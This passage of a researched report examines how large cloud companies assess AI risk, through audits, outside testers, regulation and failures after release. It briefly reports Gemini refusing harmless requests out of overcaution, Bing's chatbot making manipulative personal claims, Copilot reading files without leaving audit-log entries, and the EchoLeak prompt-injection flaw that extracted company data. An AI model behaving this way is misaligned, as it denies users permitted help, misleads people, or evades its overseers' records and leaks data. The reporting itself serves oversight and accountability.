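The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives Amazon's summary overall scores of about 88 for transparency and 84 for usefulness. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google's summary for its Gemma 4 model about 89 and 66, so a summary can be fairly open and still be of limited use to readers. AIAL's undated page *Amazon Nova 2* records no summary for what appears to be the same Amazon model, perhaps because the lab looked before Amazon posted one.

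A good summary can help a publisher find out whether a company might have used its books, but it reveals little about how often the finished model copies them.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Cards describe particular products, while the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire covers how a whole organisation manages AI risk. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 so that companies could report how they follow the code.

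According to OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, its seven sections cover:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- governance and incident management
- content authentication, such as watermarks
- research and investment in AI safety
- the use of AI for human and global interests

Companies answer the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* voluntarily. The OECD publishes the answers, but its account of the process includes no step for checking whether they are true. The answers are most useful for comparing what companies are willing to state publicly about the same subject, but they may not add new evidence. For example, a passage on testing in Amazon's submission refers to "this service card", which suggests that staff copied it from one of Amazon's service cards.

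The OECD's early analysis covered 19 organisations that submitted reports between February and April 2025. All of them described several layers of safeguards, and a growing number were using AI to test other AI systems. Companies that sell to consumers often published model cards, while those that sell to businesses often shared such information only with their clients. The phone company might therefore get details from its cloud supplier that researchers and the phone company's own customers can't see. Participants said reporting helped them coordinate internally and clarify responsibilities, so it may be useful even if few outsiders read the reports.

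The first round eventually produced 25 reports, which the OECD analysed later in 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes a version 2.0 open to a wider range of organisations, including those that only deploy AI. Microsoft, which helped develop the new version, says it also simplifies reporting and adds questions on agents. The OECD set a deadline of September 1, 2026 for reports to be included in its next review.

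### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card was still missing on April 9.

Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any existing one, covering their safety tests and significant limitations. It made similar commitments under the Hiroshima code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

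Google told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. People were using the model before they could read the test results, but the missing card doesn't show that Google skipped its safety tests.

Google later published a model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. One edition includes scores for a version labelled "05-06", so that edition probably dates from May or later. The March version's label contains "exp", presumably for "experimental", so Google may not have considered it a full release. That distinction would matter little to members of the public already relying on its answers.

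Google's documentation has improved since then. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model, and gave more information on training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards. Google also published a separate report on the model's dangerous abilities. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is dated October 2026, so the security teams with early access may again have had the model before the report. This time, though, Google had limited who the first users were.

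### How much should companies publish?

Companies have three good reasons to keep parts of an assessment private. A list of working attacks would help attackers, and a description of an unreleased feature would help competitors. Employees may also write less frankly if they expect journalists to read their comments. In Seoul, the companies reserved the right to withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. They also agreed to share more detailed information with their home governments.

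The GovGPT case shows how these reasons for withholding information can be applied too broadly. Callaghan Innovation's *Official Information Act 1982 request for information related to the GovGPT project* (2024) cites commercial interests and the "free and frank expression of opinions" as grounds for withholding parts of the form. The agency released a passage explaining that users might get around the chatbot's instructions, which could interest an attacker. But it withheld the table of who might benefit from GovGPT or be harmed by it, which the public would need in order to judge whether the team had overlooked anyone.

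The need for staff to speak candidly is a strong reason to keep drafts and internal disagreements private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the final list of harms or the company's grounds for a release. Similarly, security justifies keeping attack prompts secret, but usually doesn't justify withholding the share of attacks that succeeded.

An outsider checking Microsoft's statement that Cowork resists attack better would need to know which version Microsoft tested, what it compared that version with, the attack success rate, the number of tries and the judge's error rates. If Microsoft published these, competitors would learn roughly how secure Cowork is, but so would the businesses deciding whether to give it access to their email.

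Even then, readers could check only whether the claim followed from the results Microsoft chose to report. They would need access to the internal records to find out whether Microsoft had left out a failed test.

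## Who checks the assessments from outside the company?

Few outsiders see a company's internal records or test its products before release. Those who do are mainly auditors who certify how the company manages AI, specialists it invites to test its models, and regulators. The company chooses its auditors and most of its testers. Regulators don't need its consent, but those in the EU gained full powers over general-purpose AI models only on August 2, 2026.

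### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, people and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. To be certified, a company must have a method for assessing AI risks, decide how to treat each one, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

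According to AWS's *AI lifecycle risk management*, an impact assessment under the standard should cover mostly the same topics as Microsoft's form and also explain how people can challenge the results. AWS advises companies to repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they deploy any new AI function.

The standard lets each company choose its assessment method and how much risk to accept. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The phone company could keep its 25-point scale and accept any risk up to 10, and a rival with a limit of 4 could get the same certificate.

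Two documents determine what a certificate means. The scope lists the products and services that the management system covers. The statement of applicability lists the controls the company uses and the reasons for leaving out any controls in the standard's annex. The phone company doesn't train models, for example, so it might leave out some controls on training data. A certificate normally shows the scope but only refers to the statement, so a customer who reads the certificate alone won't learn which controls the company left out.

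### How the audits work

A company hires a certification body to audit it, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. According to AWS, Amazon's certifier is Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board oversees. In July 2025, a firm called Mastermind certified Microsoft's Security Copilot and the models in Microsoft's Foundry service.

That same month, ISO (2025) issued ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for firms that certify AI management. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body, explains that auditors needed specific competence criteria because the market was new. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft 365 Copilot had all obtained their first certificates by March 2025, before the rules existed. Their auditors had only the general rules for certifying management systems, which contain nothing specific to AI.

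Auditors read policies, interview staff and examine a sample of records. Suppose a company completed 400 risk assessments, and in 20 of them the team copied its answers from an older product. An auditor who picks 20 assessments at random has about a 35% chance of missing all the copied ones.

The certifier EY CertifyPoint acknowledges this limit on a Google Cloud certificate for quality management, writing that sample-based certification does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". That certificate covers a different standard but uses the same kind of audit.

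Certificates usually last three years. During that time, the auditor returns for shorter surveillance audits to check that the company still follows its procedures and has dealt with earlier problems. If it has not, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### What the certificates cover

| | Products covered | Latest published audit result |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | No findings, November 2025 |
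| **Microsoft** | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Foundry, Security Copilot, Copilot Studio, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Health and two versions of Dragon Copilot, a tool for clinicians | No failures to meet the standard, March 2026 (Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat and Copilot Studio) |
| **Google** | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | None found |

Amazon's list comes from Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, which gives the scope as Amazon announced it in November 2024. AWS refers customers to the certificate for the current scope. Only half of the listed services are mainly for generative AI, since Textract extracts text from documents and Transcribe turns speech into text. Alexa and Amazon's shopping assistant aren't on the list.

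A certificate can also cover a service but exclude part of it. AWS's *获得 ISO 和 CSA STAR 认证*, the Chinese version of its list of services covered by several other certificates, includes Bedrock but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, where customers can find many other companies' models. A business that relies on a certificate needs to check that the certificate covers the part of the service the business uses.

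Microsoft has the longest list of named AI products. It doesn't include Bing Image Creator or the consumer version of Copilot, although Microsoft doesn't present the list as complete. Google's scope is harder to compare because "Google Cloud Platform" includes many services.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* calls the March 2026 audit a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit. "Surveillance audit" fits better because Copilot had received its first certificate only a year earlier.

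Microsoft had changed its reviews considerably that year. According to Help Net Security, it combined several review steps, reserved more senior oversight for higher-impact products, and began using AI agents to help engineers complete assessments. People still make the final decisions. A clean audit suggests the new process meets the standard, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the shorter process catches as many problems as the old one.

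### Why a certified company can release an unsafe product

Suppose the phone company applies for a certificate after launching its support assistant. The auditor asks for the risk register, the impact assessment, the chief risk officer's approval and proof that staff reassess the assistant before they change its model. These are all satisfactory, so the company passes.

Support staff can still read customers' card numbers in the logs, because the company accepted that risk. The team also recorded that it had not tested requests sent as photographs. If the permission checks fail on photographs, the auditor probably won't find out, because auditors check whether the company tests its assistant and don't usually attack it themselves.

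The opposite can also happen. A very safe assistant could cause problems in an audit because nobody assessed it before launch.

Certification is still useful because many failures start with skipped work. An auditor would probably have questioned the blank sign-off row in New Zealand's GovGPT form, for instance. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes the benefit as independent confirmation that the company applies the framework needed to manage AI risks effectively.

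Companies also release new features between audits. Copilot Cowork, the email agent, is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it presumably falls under that certificate. But Microsoft put Cowork on general release in June 2026, about three months after the audit. The auditor could have examined the process Cowork would go through, but not the final decision to release it.

A supplier's certificate doesn't extend to its customers. Microsoft and AWS both say customers who want certification need their own audits. Collab365 adds that Copilot's certificate doesn't cover a customer's files, permissions or agents, which largely determine what Copilot could reveal to the wrong employee.

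### Reviews by EY and Coalfire

Companies also hire consultants to review their AI governance. EY's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* describes how the firm examined Copilot's impact assessments, tests for harmful output, safety filters and monitoring before the first certification. EY found that product teams assessed risks during development and included responsible AI champions.

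EY saw more of the product than most outsiders do, but it calls itself Microsoft's "long-time adviser and alliance partner" and says it helped Copilot get certified. A separate firm did the certification audit. EY reports no failure rates or serious weaknesses, so its account mostly confirms that the procedures Microsoft describes exist.

Google Cloud invited Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to compare its processes with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. Two Google executives, Manfra and Godfrey, wrote the public account, *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*. They report in the title that Coalfire found Google's AI governance "mature", but they don't give scores or list any gaps.

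Some details also raise doubts. Ian Walters, Coalfire's assessor, said that Google's AI Principles "date back more than a decade", but Google published them in 2018. He may have been thinking of earlier work. Manfra and Godfrey recommended that a company's principles explicitly list the uses it rules out. Google removed its list in February 2025, after the review, so Coalfire's favourable opinion applies to rules that Google has since changed.

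### SOC 2 and Germany's C5

Businesses often ask cloud suppliers for two older kinds of report, SOC 2 and C5. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A C5 report is based on a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

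Google Cloud lists SOC 2 and C5 for Gemini for Google Cloud, its AI assistant for developers and other cloud customers, but the list shows only that the product complies. SOC 2 has no separate category for AI, and neither does the 2020 edition of C5 that Google cites. An auditor might check who can change an assistant's standing instructions, but would not normally check whether the assistant invents facts. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which publishes C5, released a separate catalogue for AI services, AIC4, in 2021. It covers robustness, data quality and bias, but it predates ChatGPT and isn't on Google's list.

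These reports can still help with some AI risks, such as a leak of the phone company's customer records, because preventing such a leak depends heavily on access controls. A "Type 2" SOC 2 report covers several months and describes the auditor's tests and any failures, so it can be more informative than an ISO certificate. Companies usually share it only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

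### Outside testers at Microsoft

Auditors mostly examine the process, while outside testers examine the model or product. During the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight specialist partners, including firms and government research institutes, on severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

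Microsoft decides which risks need outside evaluation and who does it. In its 2025 answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, it said it identifies evaluators with expertise in a specific risk and engages them for "tailored evaluations". These experts have helped shape the tests by writing prompts, working with Microsoft to define risks more precisely and advising on translating tests into other languages.

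Microsoft chooses the subject that outside experts test. This makes sense for a subject such as virology, where Microsoft needs knowledge that few of its employees have. The experts can find unexpected problems within their subject, but a virologist hired to test whether a model helps with biological weapons has no reason to check whether it also encourages emotional dependence.

Microsoft has also agreed to work with government evaluators at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK. These evaluators can examine how Microsoft's models respond to misuse and to attempts to get around the safeguards. They may also know things about weapons that governments don't share with private firms.

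Neither body is a regulator, and Microsoft describes both arrangements as collaborations. Microsoft doesn't say that they test every major model, or that it has to wait for their results before a release. Its agreements with institutes in Australia and Singapore are for research on subjects such as people's emotional dependence on chatbots and the security of agents.

In 2026, Microsoft also began funding 18 university laboratories through its External Red Team Alliance. The funding is unrestricted, which gives the researchers more freedom than a testing contract would. Microsoft wants the wider network of researchers and regional specialists to take part in red teaming too, but it doesn't say how much access they will get to unreleased products.

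### Outside testers at Google and Amazon

Google names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent firms that assessed Gemini 3. It also gave the UK AISI early access to the model. The outside tests covered risks including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Google's progress report doesn't contain enough evidence for the company's conclusion that this scrutiny "validates" that its models follow its Frontier Safety Framework. An outside firm can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but to confirm that Google followed its framework, it would also have to see records of how Google set its thresholds and decided on the release. Google doesn't say in the report whether the firms saw those records, how long they had the model, or whether they could test it without its filters.

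Amazon has published more about its testers' findings for its Nova models, including some unfavourable ones. But Amazon's own employees wrote the evaluations that contain those findings.

| | Access | Who chooses the questions | What the testers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private firms, Microsoft** | Not described in detail | Microsoft chooses the risk; experts help write the tests | Not stated |
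| **Private firms, Google** | Access to Gemini 3; terms not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **US CAISI, Microsoft** | Microsoft's models and systems | Shared work on testing methods | Not stated |
| **UK AISI, Google** | Early access to models | Shared research programme | Joint reports; other terms not stated |

A company can choose which testers to quote, and if a firm also needs the company's permission to publish, readers may see only the favourable results. Joint reports have a milder version of this problem, since Google would presumably have to agree to the wording. Neither Microsoft nor Google explains in its account of outside testing what happens when a tester thinks a model should not be released.

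### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2, 2025, these developers have had to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including with hostile prompts, then assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

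The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have signed. For models with systemic risk, companies must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must send the EU's AI Office a report with their risk assessment and reasons for releasing the model. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable people.

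The Code probably influenced what companies write down. Microsoft says it updated its framework for advanced models in early 2026 partly to align with new regulation, but that the changes did not alter its operational policy. The rules may therefore have made Microsoft more open without making it more careful. Under the Code, Amazon would have to assess loss of control and manipulation for any Nova model with systemic risk, although its framework has no threshold for either.

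Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €250 billion, the maximum would be €7.5 billion.

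No fine against Microsoft, Google or Amazon under these rules appears to be public yet. That is only weak evidence that the companies comply, because the enforcement powers are only a few months old and the AI Office can ask for information without announcing it.

### The delay for high-risk applications

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control. Their developers will have to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, keep technical records and logs, and make sure people can oversee the system.

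These rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay for systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported. The change became law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

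The EU can already examine a developer's assessment of a powerful model, but because of the delay, its detailed rules for assessing a recruitment tool built on that model won't apply for another year. Even then, most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will be able to check their own compliance without an outside auditor.

Microsoft has started to prepare for new laws. It uses its sensitive-use reviews to spot products that may count as high-risk under them, and is matching its criteria to legal categories such as healthcare, law enforcement and biometric identification.

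The Omnibus left some duties close to their original dates, including the requirement that developers of generative AI mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to older ones since December 2. In July, Microsoft signed a separate EU code on marking. The company combines watermarks with a verifiable record of where an image or other file came from.

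Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also banned further uses of AI and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The Commission had proposed that the Office supervise applications as well as models when the same company develops both. That condition fits the Gemini app, which runs on Google's own models, better than Copilot Cowork, which runs on Anthropic's.

### California's laws

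California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

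The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An assistant that leaked a million phone bills would probably not qualify.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Employees who report serious dangers get legal protection, which could be valuable because they may know about a failed test that the company left out of its published summary.

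California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual sales of $250 billion takes in that much in about two minutes, so the legal duty to be truthful and the bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law doesn't require them to assess whether the product is safe, and it sets no penalty of its own.

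### Other laws

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required organisations to assess the risks before they use personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. In Europe, the phone company would probably have to do this for its assistant, and a cloud company would have to do it for many consumer products. An organisation that fails to do so can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. The assessment focuses on what happens to people's data, so it could miss bad advice that involves no misuse of data.

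China requires a government check before many public generative AI services are released. Since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion, including cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical targets, including a test in which at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. That target is more definite than terms such as "meaningful" or "severe", but the banned content includes political speech, so a high score partly measures censorship.

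| Law | What it requires | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Documents for all models; tests, risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Risk management, records and human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
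| **California SB 53** | Published framework, risk summaries and incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| **California AB 2013** | Published description of training data | January 2026 | None in the law itself |
| **GDPR, privacy assessments** | Assessment before risky uses of personal data | May 2018 | 2% of turnover or €10 million |

For the percentage fines, the higher of the two amounts is the limit.

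### How the three compare

| | Independence | Access | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certification auditors** | The company hires them, but accreditation rules limit conflicts of interest | Policies, staff and a sample of records | Loss of the certificate |
| **Outside testers** | The company chooses most of them; government institutes don't depend on its fees | Models or products, on terms the company agrees to | Advice, which the company can usually reject |
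| **Regulators** | Independent of the company, though open to political pressure | In the EU, documents and powerful models; in California, mainly published and reported information | Fines and, in the EU, orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

Regulators have the strongest powers, but they can't examine every release and often need specialists to interpret the results. Testers are the most likely to find an unknown flaw, although they have little power to make the company fix it. Auditors visit regularly and see how the company works across many products, so they are in a good position to notice a team that skips assessments.

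All three could still miss a weakness in a product like Copilot Cowork. If Microsoft had underestimated how often a hidden instruction can make Cowork send a confidential file, a certification auditor might confirm that Microsoft ran the test without checking the result. Microsoft doesn't say that outside firms tested Cowork. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, Anthropic is responsible for the Claude models inside Cowork. The AI Act also doesn't classify an ordinary office assistant as high-risk, and Cowork's refusal to evaluate employees helps keep it out of that category. A data protection authority could investigate if personal data leaked, but probably only after someone complained.

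## Do the assessments catch what later goes wrong?

When an assessment works, the public never gets the dangerous version of a product and usually doesn't learn that it existed. Suppose one company's reviewers catch 95 of 100 serious flaws and another's catch five of ten. Both companies release five flaws and get about the same amount of bad press, although the first has much better reviewers. Companies could make this difference visible by publishing what their reviews changed, but they rarely do. One exception, which Microsoft selected itself, is the stricter child-safety filter for MAI-Image-1.

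Failures after release are easier to study than problems caught before it. A failure may have occurred because staff did not foresee the risk, foresaw it but tested for it poorly, or knew about the flaw and accepted it. It may also have been outside the scope of the review.

| Failure | Who brought it to light | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Users, then journalists | Outside the review |
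| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Users | Foreseen but poorly tested |
| Copilot Designer, 2024 | A Microsoft engineer | Known and accepted, at least after he reported it |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | A security firm | Foreseen but poorly tested |
| Amazon Q coding extension, 2025 | Outside researchers and the press | Outside a review of the AI itself |
| Copilot audit logs, 2025 | Two security companies | Possibly known for a year |
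| Copilot Studio logs, 2025–26 | A security company | Known, fixed and poorly retested |

Staff could have named the general risk in advance in all seven cases. Naming a general risk is much easier than finding the particular flaw, so the table doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. The table also leaves out every flaw they caught.

### Bing in India

According to Microsoft's 2023 description, its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI was supposed to review the most capable models before their "first release or downstream deployment". In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Microsoft did so without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes a New Yorker investigation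 of April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know about it. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 in India, but later confirmed it.

Indian users were complaining about Microsoft's Bing chatbot by November 2022, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023. The chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

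Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such behaviour by the company's chatbot was "impossible to discover in the lab", Fortune (2023) reported. That may be true of the lab, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on real users in India. Semafor criticised the company for not initially revealing that test or what it might have learned from it.

It is unclear whether the complaints reached the people who approved the launch. If they did, Microsoft accepted a known risk. If they didn't, it exposed users to an unreviewed model and then failed to learn from their experience.

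### Gemini and Copilot Designer

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that staff had tuned the product to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

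Google had foreseen the risk of biased pictures, but its safeguard overcorrected and caused a different failure. The product would have had an excellent score on a test that counts how many kinds of people appear in pictures of nurses and bosses. The testers also needed to request pictures in which variety would be wrong, such as pictures of particular historical groups.

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on the company's image tool, Copilot Designer, began testing its underlying technology in his spare time. He found that the tool could produce violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes in reply to fairly ordinary requests. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission about the problem. He told CNBC that Microsoft had acknowledged his concerns but refused to withdraw the product.

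Microsoft pointed to its internal reporting channels, and within days it blocked some of the prompts that Jones and CNBC had used. The company had therefore known about the problem for some time before it blocked them. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers had accepted the same risk before launch, because Microsoft has not published their decision.

### EchoLeak and Amazon Q

In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an outsider extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

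EchoLeak was a form of prompt injection, a type of attack Microsoft had known about for years and had built defences against, so "poorly tested" may be a little harsh. Nobody has a fully reliable defence, so reviewers could have known that some attacks would get through and accepted that risk. If they did, the customers whose data was at stake would have wanted to know how large Microsoft thought the risk was.

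A month later, someone added instructions for deleting users' files and cloud resources to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. AWS said the added code failed to run because of a mistake in it, and that no customer resources were affected. It then replaced the release. This case had less to do with a model's behaviour than the previous one did.

This weakness concerned who could change the software, so a team could have tested the assistant's answers for months without finding it. Ordinary security reviewers should have caught it. Customers escaped harm mainly because the attacker made an error.

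### Missing records in Copilot

Businesses use audit logs to find out who opened which files, such as when a hospital needs to investigate who has read a patient's records. In July 2025, a researcher found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file without leaving an entry in the log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. This could happen by accident, leaving gaps in a company's log even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

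Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August. It told the researcher that it would not issue a formal public notice, explaining at first that customers did not have to install anything and later that the flaw was not "critical". The first reason makes sense for the repair but not for logs that were already incomplete, which a hospital, for example, could still be relying on after the fix.

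Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft still called what appears to be the same issue "novel" in its 2026 report. If Bargury's disclosure reached the right team, Microsoft left a known flaw in place for about a year.

Microsoft's monitoring did help afterwards, because a separate, more detailed logging system had recorded the activity. Staff searched more than 90 million security logs for affected customers and found no evidence of harm and no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Microsoft's account omits its decision not to notify customers and whether customers could search the detailed records themselves.

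Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a similar problem in another Microsoft product, which businesses use to build agents. The product had failed to log certain changes to how people shared, published and signed in to agents. Datadog reported this in September 2025, and Microsoft fixed it by October 5. Two of the four affected types of record later became unreliable again and were still unreliable when Datadog published its findings in March 2026.

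Datadog sells tools that detect suspicious changes to agents, so it benefits from publicising such gaps. But its dates are specific, and they point to a weakness that a better list of risks would not fix, because Microsoft already knew what had gone wrong. Its engineers needed to repeat the same test after each update. RAMPART, a tool Microsoft released two months later, is meant to work this way.

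### Harm from customers' own uses

Some alleged harms never come before a product's reviewers. In IPJC's *Alignment Report*, a shareholder proposal, investors asked Amazon to report on whether its sales of AI and cloud services match its responsible AI principles. They allege that Israel's military used AWS to store surveillance data and, in some cases, to help with air strikes that killed civilians. They also object to Amazon's work for US immigration authorities and to facial recognition in its Ring doorbells.

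These are the investors' claims, based mostly on press investigations and campaign groups' reports. According to the proposal, Amazon's contract with Israel prevents the company from suspending the service even if the customer breaks AWS's terms. If so, Amazon gave up an important safeguard when it signed the contract, and a release review that only tests the technology would not reveal this.

### Microsoft's 2025 case data

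Microsoft publishes figures on problems that people report to its Security Response Center. In 2025 the centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft also classifies cases by impact:

| Classification | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Disclosure of information | 21.3% |
| Spoofing (posing as someone or something else) | 7.8% |
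| Seven other kinds of impact or defence | 18.0% |
| Staff found no vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Staff found no safety harm | 7.4% |
| Staff could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |

If the reported shares refer to the roughly 600 escalated cases, about 80 of those involved AI-derived harm. In roughly 40% of cases, staff decided there was no vulnerability or safety harm, or could not reproduce the problem.

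The 13% is the share of cases classed as AI-derived harm. If security researchers had reported twice as many data leaks, that share would have fallen without any product becoming safer. Microsoft gives neither the number of failures nor the number of times people used its products, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 13% or the 600.

The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. If the phone company began paying people to report flaws in its support assistant, it might get three times as many reports about the same software. Microsoft's figures could rise because its products got worse or because more researchers examined them. A single case can also be one strange reply or a fault that affects thousands of businesses, as the audit-log flaw might have done.

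Public databases have similar limits, because an incident that a company fixes without disclosing it may never appear in them. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) recorded the audit-log flaw only after Pistachio had made it public.

### Studies of how companies do this work

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said their companies acted mainly in response to bad publicity or outside pressure. Interviewees also described incentives that rewarded other goals.

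*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems through interviews with 25 people working on AI ethics in technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches. Managers wanted numbers, which were hard to provide for ethical problems. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the employees relied on, which is relevant to Google's decision to move its responsibility team. People who raised concerns often took a personal risk.

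Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They concluded that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and give a worried employee something official to point to, but that this would depend on the company's culture.

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) studied impact assessments more directly in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work*. They interviewed 25 industry researchers, designed a new form with them and 16 other specialists, and tried it with 15 research interns. The trial could show whether the form helped people think about harm, but not whether it made any product safer.

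These four studies are small, and people who volunteer to discuss AI ethics may be unusually frustrated or committed. Most of the fieldwork also predates the current review systems at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. None of the studies followed a set of products from assessment to release and compared the predicted harms with what later happened. A company could do this with its own records by taking 200 old assessments, listing the later incidents involving those products, and counting how many the teams had predicted.

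### Independent ratings

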